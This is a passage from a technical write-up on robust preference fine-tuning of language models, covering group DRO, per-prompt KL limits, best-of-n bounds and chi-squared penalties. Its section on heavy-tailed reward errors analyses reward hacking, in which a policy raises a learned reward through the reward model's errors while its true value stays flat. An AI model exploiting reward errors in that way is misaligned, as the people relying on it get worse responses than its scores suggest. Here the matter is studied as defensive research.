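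In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found a general form of this pattern in classification. They studied balls defined by f-divergences, a family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robust training with common losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, but with different confidence.

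Confidence matters in a language model because the model samples its responses. With β = 0.1, a margin of log 9 multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by about 3.5 billion. KLDPO multiplies the odds by 59,049 with τ = 1 and by only 7.4 with τ = 0.1. Hu and colleagues' result therefore holds for the ranking of two responses, but not for how often the policy gives each one.

When accuracy is measured as the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, a common evaluation measure, a developer who selects β by worst-case accuracy in a KL ball will choose the same value as one who uses average accuracy, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Each pair is either right or wrong, so the adversary can only shift weight toward the wrong ones, and the worst case depends only on how many of them there are. In a ball of 0.1 nats, an error rate of 5% becomes about 17% and an error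 rate of 10% becomes about 26%. Hu and colleagues attribute this equivalence partly to the flexibility of the ball and propose limiting the adversary to structured shifts, such as shifts between named groups. Worst-group and average accuracy can favor different policies, because a policy can make fewer errors overall and still make more in one group.

### When one model cannot fit every group

Even if the groups can be identified from the prompts, a model may lack the capacity to perform well on all of them. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier and two groups that need different boundaries. With average training, the classifier is correct on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while with worst-group training it is correct on 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy, weighting both groups equally, rises from 77.5% to 82.5%. But if the majority makes up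 more than about 63% of the population, worst-group training lowers overall accuracy.

The synthetic experiment by Ramesh and colleagues has the same kind of conflict. Two groups share a log-linear policy with four parameters, trained on 300 preference pairs. Under the published formulas, both groups have identical rewards for every state and action. But the group label swaps the policy's features, so one group needs the parameters (1, 3, 1, 3) and the other needs (3, 1, 3, 1). GR-DPO reached a lower worst-group validation loss than DPO. A policy with four separate parameters for each group could have fitted both, so the experiment shows what robust training can do when a model is too small for its task. Large language models have far more capacity, but training only a small added matrix or freezing the model's body can still restrict what fine-tuning changes.

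A limit on the average KL divergence over all prompts also links them, because more divergence on one prompt leaves less for the others.

When groups conflict, worst-group training amounts to choosing group weights. Słowik and Bottou prove that, if the group losses are differentiable, every local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of a weighted average of those losses. For a convex loss, such as DPO with a log-linear policy, that point is also a global minimum of the weighted average. In the 90/10 example, weighting the two groups equally gives the worst-group solution.

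Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the equivalence between minimising the worst-case loss and minimising a weighted average can fail when the loss is not convex. In their counterexample, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou expect this to matter little for large networks, and point out that the usual alternating algorithms would not find such a solution anyway.

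In practice, the harder problem is finding the right weights. On MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by the inverse of its frequency. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below the 66.4% from training on average loss, while group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 77.7%. The fixed weights appear to have emphasized the rare group so much that the model fitted it at the expense of the others.

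### When the model fits every training pair

With finite data, a large model can often bring the training loss on every example close to zero. Reweighting can then barely reduce the average or worst-group training loss, but the model can still fail on new examples from a rare group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background usually predicts the label. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the model classifies hair colour, and blond men are the smallest group. For MultiNLI, they grouped the examples by label and by the presence of negation words. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

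| Dataset | Training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, a result they play down. Strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, makes the gaps look larger partly because it hurt training on average loss. When they tuned both methods over a wider range of settings, group DRO led by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

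Later theory by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explains why the weights can stop mattering. It covers any method that changes the weights of examples during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is their term for average training. They start with a linear model that has more parameters than examples and is trained with a squared loss. Every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can only move in the directions those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the examples. The weights affect the route to that point but not its location. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, average training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

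This result applies directly to GR-IPO when only the last layer changes and the policy update has the exact solution given earlier. If S, the matrix of feature differences, is square and invertible, meaning there are as many independent pairs as parameters, the weight matrix W cancels and the solution is S⁻¹**1**/(2β). GR-IPO's group weights can affect its final solution only if the pairs are too numerous or too inconsistent to fit exactly.

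DPO has no such endpoint. If some direction in parameter space ranks every pair correctly, moving further in that direction always lowers the loss, so no finite parameters minimize it. As noted earlier, the KL penalty does not stop the margins from growing. Zhai and colleagues cover this case for the logistic loss, which DPO uses. The parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin across the training examples, for parameters of a given length. This direction does not depend on how the examples are weighted. For a log-linear policy, DPO is logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l), so the theorem applies.

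Its conditions are restrictive, however. The feature differences must be linearly independent, so a dataset the size of *Olmo 3*'s would need at least 259,922 features. Each record's weight must also converge to a positive value. KLDPO meets this condition if all the losses go to zero, because the weights then become equal. A total variation adversary that removes the easiest records from every batch does not meet it. Zhai and colleagues could not extend the unregularised logistic result to neural networks, because their approximation fails as the parameters grow. So none of these theorems covers DPO on a whole language model.

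### Stopping before the losses vanish

The limit is a poor guide to a run that ends early. Suppose a common group has 99% of the training weight and a rare group has 1%. Their features do not overlap, and each group's margin m grows at a rate equal to the group's weight times the gradient factor σ(−m). After 100 units of training time, the common group's loss is 0.01 and the rare group's is 0.50. With equal weights, both would be 0.02. After 10,000 units, ordinary training has also brought the rare group's loss down to 0.01, so reweighting mostly changes how soon the model learns the rare group.

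This case is the more relevant one because DPO runs are usually short. Corrado and colleagues trained their specialists for three epochs. At β = 0.1, reaching a loss of 0.01 on a pair requires the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response to rise 46 nats above its value under the reference policy. Group weights can still affect a run that stops far short of this. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage for their method when the groups are balanced and similarly difficult, as one would expect if the method mainly helps with groups that the model would otherwise learn late.

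Of the three tasks above, MultiNLI is the closest to preference fine-tuning, because it involves fine-tuning a pretrained language model for only a few epochs. Group DRO's gain of almost 12 points there is encouraging, but the groups were built around negation words, which were already known to be a misleading cue, and a developer seldom knows the equivalent cue in preference data. Zhai and colleagues also cite two large comparisons on more realistic tasks, in which robust methods mostly failed to beat average training, even with early stopping.

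A penalty on the parameters can preserve the effect of reweighting in a longer run, but only if it noticeably worsens the training fit. For very wide networks with a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularised, reweighted model reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised average training by an amount of order √ε. When they added a weak penalty in the six-image demonstration, all three methods still converged to the same parameters, but not when the penalty was a hundred times as strong.

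Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* attributes the failure of reweighting to exponentially decaying losses, such as the logistic loss, rather than to model size. In the example with non-overlapping features, doubling a group's weight eventually adds only log 2, or 0.69, to its margin, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. If the loss falls like 1/m instead, doubling the weight multiplies the margin by about 1.26, however long training lasts. A developer could replace the logistic loss in DPO with one of this kind, but the theory behind it concerns linear classifiers, and the new loss would no longer correspond to the Bradley-Terry model.

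None of these changes helps if the model has memorised a rare group, because the group's training loss is then low and the adversary in GR-DPO gives it little weight. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. They added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. In the running example with 10,000 pairs and C = 1, this would add 0.10 to group D's loss and 0.01 to group A's. The correction is easy to add to GR-DPO, but it depends only on group size, so a developer still needs held-out pairs from each rare group to check whether the policy generalises.

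## Limiting divergence on each prompt instead of on average

The objectives so far change how much weight each prompt gets in training. A developer can instead limit how far the policy may move from the reference policy on each prompt. This needs neither group labels nor an ambiguity set, because a limit that holds on every prompt also holds under every mix of prompts. The limit can stop fine-tuning from drastically changing the responses to a rare prompt, but it doesn't improve them, because it restricts the policy's movement and not its loss.

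### Three kinds of limit

Let KL_x be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy on prompt x, and let k be a budget in nats. A developer can limit the average divergence, the divergence on every prompt, or the probability ratio of every response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\mathrm{KL}_x]\le k,\qquad \mathrm{KL}_x\le k\;\text{ for all }x,\qquad \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\le e^{k}\;\text{ for all }x,y.$$

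A ratio cap of e^k keeps every log-ratio at or below k, so the divergence on each prompt, and therefore the average, is also at most k. A limit on the average does not limit each prompt in the same way, because the average can stay small while the divergence on a few prompts is very large, as in the first section. Under an average limit of k, the policy can diverge by up to k/s nats on a group that makes up a share s of prompts, so it can move further on rarer groups. If k = 1, the divergence on a group with 1% of prompts can reach 100 nats. If that group made up 20% of prompts in a new population, the average would rise to 20 nats without any change in the policy.

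Averaging the divergence over prompts is still the standard choice, for example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study a family of alternatives to the KL divergence, but they also average these over prompts. Like *Olmo 3*, *DAPO* (2025) leaves the KL term out of its reinforcement learning system for long reasoning, on the grounds that such training moves the model far from its starting point anyway. Few published methods seem to enforce a separate limit on every prompt.

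### How a single β divides the divergence among prompts

Suppose the policy reaches the optimum π\* on every prompt. With λ = 1/β and ψ(λ) = log 𝔼[exp(λr)], where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses to x, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi^*)=\lambda\psi'(\lambda)-\psi(\lambda).$$

For small λ, ψ(λ) is approximately λ𝔼[r] + ½λ²Var(r|x). Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi^*)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r|x)}{2\beta^2}.$$

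The approximation is good when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, and it is exact when the rewards are normally distributed. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, the variance is 0.25. At β = 2 the formula gives 0.031 nats and the true value is 0.030, but at β = 0.5 it gives 0.50 and the true value is 0.33.

The policy therefore diverges about a hundred times as much on a prompt whose rewards have ten times the standard deviation. Suppose the rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 5 on the remaining 1%. At β = 1, the policy diverges by 0.125 nats on the common prompts and 12.5 on the rare ones. The average is only 0.25 nats, and half of it comes from the rare prompts.

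This allocation is efficient if the rewards are correct. At the optimum, additional divergence raises expected reward at the same rate on every prompt, β per nat, so no other division of the same total would give a higher average reward. But rewards can also vary widely because the reward model is erratic on unfamiliar prompts, where it was trained on few comparisons. A single β then lets the policy diverge most on the prompts where the reward is least reliable.

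### Giving each prompt its own β

To cap the divergence at k on every prompt, add a multiplier μ(x) ≥ 0 to the penalty. The best policy keeps its earlier form, with β replaced by

$$\beta(x)=\beta+\mu(x).$$

The multiplier is zero on prompts where the divergence is already below k, and on other prompts it rises until the divergence equals k. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) swaps the objective and the constraint, minimising the divergence on a prompt subject to a minimum expected reward. It derives the same kind of policy, with the constraint's multiplier in place of 1/β.

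With normal rewards, β(x) is the larger of β and the standard deviation divided by √(2k). In the example, a cap of 0.5 nats leaves β(x) at 1 on the common prompts, so nothing changes there, and raises it to 5 on the rare ones. On the rare prompts, the divergence falls from 12.5 to 0.5 nats and the expected gain in reward falls from 25 to 5.

It makes sense to keep the ordinary penalty alongside the cap. Without it, the policy would diverge by the full 0.5 nats even on a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, and differences that small may be noise.

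Enforcing the cap requires measuring the divergence on individual prompts, which is harder than measuring an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers estimate the divergence by sampling tokens from the trained model and computing their probabilities under the reference model. Suppose the trained model gives 1% of its probability on one prompt to responses with a log-ratio of 100. The true divergence is about 1 nat, but 85% of the time a set of 16 samples would include none of those responses, and the estimate would be close to zero.

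In DPO, β(x) can replace β in the margin because Z(x) still cancels. But choosing β(x) requires knowing the spread of the rewards, which DPO does not estimate. A larger β(x) also does not guarantee that the policy stays within the cap, because DPO's margins can still grow without limit.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, with states in place of prompts. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) proves a lower bound on an updated policy's performance that subtracts a multiple of the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. The bound uses the maximum because the new policy may reach states that the old one seldom visited. The paper describes a limit on every state as impractical because it involves so many constraints, and limits the average divergence over visited states instead.

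They could test a limit on the maximum divergence only on cart-pole, a task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy learned somewhat more slowly than with a limit on the average divergence, and they concluded that the two limits have similar effects. This is weak evidence for language models because the cart-pole policy had six parameters, so it could hardly change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others. Their limit also applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

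### How common a rare behaviour can become

Suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour on a prompt with probability q, and the trained policy shows it with probability p. Sorting responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}_x.$$

The table shows what each limit allows when q is one in a million on every prompt.

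| Limit k (nats) | Average KL: share of prompts on which the behaviour can be certain | KL on every prompt: highest probability | Ratio cap e^k: highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72% | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 7.2% | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 36% | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 72% | 76% | 2.2% |

If the reference policy produces a behaviour with probability q = 10⁻⁶, making it certain on a prompt requires a KL divergence of log(1/q), or 13.8 nats. An average limit of 1 nat lets the policy do this on any 7.2% of prompts. A 1-nat limit on every prompt prevents this, but both limits allow a probability of 9.5% on every prompt, which is the highest overall frequency either permits. So the per-prompt limit stops the policy from concentrating the behaviour on a few prompts, but does not lower its maximum overall frequency.

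KL limits restrict rare behaviours only weakly because raising a behaviour's probability from q under the reference policy to p adds roughly p log(p/q) to the divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. If q were one in a billion, a 1-nat limit would still allow 5.9%, whereas a ratio cap of e would allow 2.7 in a billion. But the ratio cap restricts good changes just as strictly. If the reference policy answers clearly 1% of the time, the trained policy can do so at most 2.7% of the time. None of the three limits helps on prompts where the reference policy often behaves badly.

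The highest-reward policy under a ratio cap of M takes the top 1/M of the reference policy's responses to a prompt and makes each of them M times as likely. Its expected reward is like CVaR, but averaged over the best responses instead of the worst. AI safety researchers call such a policy a quantilizer.

### Best-of-n sampling

One common method satisfies a ratio cap automatically. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The method can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, so

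$$\pi_n(y|x)\;\le\;n\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x).$$

This bound holds on every prompt, whatever the reward model's errors. With n = 16, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy can reach at most 16 in a million.

The method depends only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by ten or adding a constant changes nothing, so the policy does not diverge more on prompts with widely spread rewards. If the rewards have no ties and no single response is likely, the divergence on each prompt is log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. A policy restricted only by a KL limit of 1.84 nats could show the one-in-a-million behaviour 16.5% of the time.

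The drawback is that every use requires generating n responses, and even a thousand draws give a divergence of only 5.9 nats. A developer could train a network to imitate the results, but the bound would not apply to that network, because it might generalise badly on prompts missing from its training data.

### Near access-freeness

A per-prompt limit also appears in research on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular copyrighted work C. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

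$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot|x)\big)\le k,$$

where Δ is either the largest log-ratio or the KL divergence, measured in bits. With the largest log-ratio, no output or set of outputs can be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. A safe model should reproduce a long work only by a very unlikely accident, so the bound makes copying very unlikely too.

With the KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the log-ratio of a sampled response is nearly always close to its average. The policy that shows a one-in-a-million behaviour 9.5% of the time violates this assumption. Its log-ratio averages 1 nat but is about 11.5 on the responses that show the behaviour and slightly negative on all others.

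Their simplest construction splits the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The final model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Each model never reproduces the other's work, so the combined model reproduces neither work, and no output is more than twice as likely as under either model.

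A second algorithm, CP-k, works with any existing model. It samples an output, accepts it if its log-ratio to every safe model is at most k, and otherwise tries again. If CP-k accepts a share ν(x) of the model's outputs on a prompt, the final log-ratio is at most k + log₂(1/ν(x)). The guarantee therefore varies by prompt, loosening by 1 bit when half the outputs pass and by 6.6 bits when only 1% do.

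The same test could enforce a ratio cap after preference fine-tuning, with the reference policy as the safe model. If a response fails the test, the developer can return a fresh response from the reference policy instead of retrying. The probability of returning any given response is then at most M times its reference probability from passing the test, plus at most its reference probability from the fallback. The ratio is therefore at most M + 1 on every prompt, including prompts nobody anticipated in training.

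The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the policy. If typical responses have a log-ratio of 10, within the range of Rafailov and colleagues' KL targets, M must be about 22,000 for most of them to pass. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model could then reach a probability of 2.2%. A smaller M would give a stronger guarantee, but most responses would come from the reference model.

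Divergence can also accumulate over a series of prompts, even when it is limited on each one. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition gives no guarantee when a user combines many prompts. With a ratio cap of e on each response, a particular combination of ten responses can be up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference policy.

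### Why adapting β is not a constraint

Two variants of DPO change β during training, but neither sets a limit on divergence. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best β depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. On the original pairs, whose responses were similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a weaker model's output, a larger β helped.

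β-DPO therefore sets β for each batch:

$$\beta_{\rm batch}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0.$$

Here M̄ is the batch's average margin, computed with a base value β₀. M₀ is a moving average of past margins, and α sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above M₀ gets a β of 0.15. Wu and colleagues also filter out pairs with unusual margins. They considered a separate β for each pair but found that it could make training unstable. In a batch of 64, a pair from a rare group contributes only 1/64 of the average, so its β depends almost entirely on the other prompts.

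ε-DPO does set β for each pair. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. They do this without extra training by extrapolating the policy's token scores away from the reference policy's, or moving them back toward them. If the preference for the labelled response grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets β/(1+ε). If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets β/(1−ε). Otherwise β stays the same. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two alternatives are 0.099 and 0.101, and the average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

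Lee and colleagues motivate varying β across pairs by treating it as the multiplier of a constraint on divergence, and they argue that a single value is suboptimal. But their rule sets no limit k on that divergence, so it lowers β when moving further from the reference policy would separate the two responses better, even if the policy has already moved far on that prompt.

More generally, a larger β in the DPO loss can slow the policy's divergence but cannot reverse it. If the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 20, raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 shrinks the gradient from 0.012 to 0.007, but the gradient still widens the gap. A real constraint would measure the divergence on the prompt and add a penalty that grows until the policy returns within the limit. Both methods may still improve average benchmark scores, as their developers report, but those scores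 don't measure the largest divergence on any prompt.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even a very tight KL limit can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t eventually exceeds every exponentially decaying function of t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

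The proof gives a total probability of c/t to responses with rewards above t. This raises the expected reward by about c or more, and the divergence it costs is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\rm ref}(U>t)}.$$

Suppose responses with rewards above t have probability t⁻³ under the reference policy, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the constructed policy gives these responses 1% of its probability, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it gives them 0.01%, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If the reference probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

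When the true value has light tails, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, so nearly all the gain in reward is error. The theorem applies to any single distribution of rewards, including the rewards on one prompt, so limiting KL on each prompt instead of on average does not solve the problem.

Under a ratio cap of M, the expected size of the error is at most M times its value under the reference policy, but the responses may not improve. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that keeps only responses with rewards above a threshold, as the best ratio-capped policy does on each prompt. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this policy's expected true value returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

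Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues state that if the error is independent of the true value, both are light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as β falls. Their proof is circular in its last step, but the result can be proved directly if the optimal policies exist. The factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so under independence a smaller β shifts probability towards responses with a high true value, regardless of the error.

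The reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. Random token sequences gave a less clear result. The tests also included a search for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the expected reward by only about 0.02.

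Kwa and colleagues add that training may never find the low-divergence policies in their theorem, and that such policies can't exist if the reward function is bounded. But they doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. They suspect that dependence between error and value explains why heavy optimisation against a reward model eventually made responses worse in earlier experiments. If so, a KL limit may fail even when the error has light tails.

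### Penalising large ratios with the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence lies between the KL divergence and a ratio cap in strictness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it without the factor of ½ used earlier for data distributions:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right]-1.$$

A ratio cap of e keeps the chi-squared divergence below e − 1, or 1.72, which in turn keeps the KL divergence below 1 nat. A behaviour with a reference probability of one in a million can reach 2.7 in a million under the ratio cap, 0.13% under the chi-squared limit, and 9.5% under the KL limit.

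The difference is largest for the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. In the example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 million. If the rewards have finite variance, a chi-squared limit bounds the gain in expected reward, even when the rewards are heavy-tailed.

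Laidlaw and colleagues use this property to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Suppose the learned and true rewards have correlation r under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The learned reward is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part. The square root is the most the unrelated part can contribute to the learned gain. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a learned gain of 0.6 guarantees only that the policy is no worse than before.

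In their language model experiment, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without regularisation lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each divergence, the median over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better responses. The chi-squared results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

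The choice of divergence also changes how the policy responds to high rewards. In their analysis of alternatives to KL, Wu and colleagues derive the best policy on each prompt for several divergences, including a mixture of chi-squared and KL. If one response has a probability ratio of 1 and another has a reward higher by 10β, the second has a ratio of about 22,000 under the KL penalty but 5.2 under the mixture.

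The chi-squared penalty is also an average over prompts, so it can be small even when the divergence on a rare group is large. The guarantee covers only the average true reward, which can rise while the true reward on that group falls. The same inequality holds on a single prompt if the developer knows the correlation between learned and true reward on that prompt. To estimate this correlation for a rare kind of prompt, the developer would have to collect reliable judgements of several responses.

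## What robustness costs in average performance

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a robust policy can at best match the average loss of a policy trained to minimise that average on the training population. Real training has limited data and imperfect optimisation, and robust methods have reportedly beaten ordinary training in several experiments, even on the original mix of prompts. Protection against distribution shift cannot explain those gains, because the mix of prompts did not change.

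### Where the cost comes from

Robustness lowers average performance most directly when groups conflict. In the earlier 90/10 example, where two groups want different responses to the same prompt, the worst-group objective raises the average loss from 0.325 to 0.693.

Unequal weights also waste data. If record i has weight w_i and the weights add up to one, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\rm eff}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{N}{1+2\chi^2(Q,P)},$$

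where N is the number of records and χ² is the chi-squared distance of the weighted data from the original data, with the factor of ½ used earlier. An average over the weighted records is about as noisy as a plain average over N_eff records, provided all of them are equally noisy. The table applies this to the running example with 10,000 pairs.

| Training weights | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|
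| Average loss | 10,000 |
| Chi-squared ball, ρ = 0.1 | 8,333 |
| KL ball, ρ = 0.1 | about 7,000 |
| Total variation ball, ρ = 0.1 | about 5,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Equal weight for each group | 967 |
| All weight on group D | 100 |

Putting all the weight on group D makes the standard error of the estimated loss ten times what it is under ordinary training. KLDPO comes close to this at τ = 0.1. The sampling method also matters. AMA-R did worse than AMA-S on safety because it drew too few safety pairs.

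Mislabelled pairs further reduce average performance because their high losses give them more weight. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the policy has a margin of 3 in favour of the better response on every pair. The loss on a mislabelled pair is then exactly 3 higher than on a correct one. KLDPO with τ = 1 gives each mislabelled pair 20 times the weight of a correct one, so together they receive 51% of the total weight. This shrinks the margins that training produces. The best margin falls from 2.94 under DPO to 1.47, and the average loss rises from 0.199 to 0.280. The policy still ranks every pair correctly, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect the higher loss.

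A radius larger than the real shift worsens these effects without any benefit. If group D's share will rise from 1% to 2%, a total variation radius of 0.01 covers the change and reduces the effective number of pairs by only 1%. A radius of 0.1 prepares the policy for a share of 11% and halves the effective number of pairs.

### Mixing average and worst-group loss

Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the pure worst case is too conservative. A trade-off parameter χ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the chi-squared distance, mixes the two objectives:

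$$\mathcal{L}_\chi(\pi)=(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g(\pi)+\chi\max_gL_g(\pi).$$

The developer fixes the weights μ_g in advance. At χ = 0 the objective is a weighted average, and at χ = 1 it is GR-DPO. Since the maximum equals the best choice of adversarial weights α_g, group g has total weight (1−χ)μ_g + χα_g. The adversary therefore controls only a share χ of the training weight and cannot reduce a group's weight below (1−χ)μ_g. In the running example with χ = 0.2, group A keeps at least 72% of the weight.

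The 90/10 example shows how the trade-off behaves when μ_g equals each group's share of the users.

| χ | Margin for the majority's response | Average loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| 0.1 | 1.450 | 0.356 | 1.661 |
| 0.2 | 0.944 | 0.423 | 1.273 |
| 0.444 or more | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Moving χ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the minority's loss by 0.64 and raises the average loss by 0.03. The next step lowers the minority's loss by 0.39 and raises the average by 0.07. The average loss is flat near its minimum, so it rises little at first, while the minority's loss falls steeply from the start. Raising χ above 0.444 has no further effect because the two groups already have equal losses.

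The choice of μ_g matters as much as χ. Ramesh and colleagues mention equal weights as an option, but in this example they give a margin of zero at every χ, so changing χ has no effect. A developer who wants to limit the drop in average performance for actual users should set μ_g to the groups' expected shares. Ramesh and colleagues leave tuning χ to future work.

### Opinions from five countries

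The experiments by Ramesh and colleagues focus on the worst group. In the synthetic tests, with 20 seeds each, they varied the sizes of two groups, how easily their responses could be told apart, or both. When only the sizes differed, in a ratio of 20 to 80, GR-DPO did slightly better than weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size. In one version of that test, GR-IPO exactly matched this much simpler correction. The advantage over inverse-size weighting was larger when the groups also differed in difficulty.

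In another version of the test, where both groups had the same features but different rewards, GR-IPO reduced the worst-group validation loss, but the actions it ranked highest had a larger worst-group reward error than those of ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error.

The language model experiment used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer became the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative became the rejected one. The team first fine-tuned the model on the popular answers for one epoch, then trained it with either IPO or GR-IPO, using five seeds. Compared with IPO, GR-IPO gave lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and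 worst countries.

Ramesh and colleagues present these results as charts and do not state how much GR-IPO raised or lowered average performance. The test sets were also small. Holding out 10% of the data left about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is about 8 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, and repeating the training with new seeds does not remove it if the test questions stay the same.

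The two countries that gained weight during training had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the charts number the groups in the order the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of the five. GR-IPO would then have helped groups that were difficult for the base model rather than groups that were rare. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' report that GR-IPO has little benefit when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

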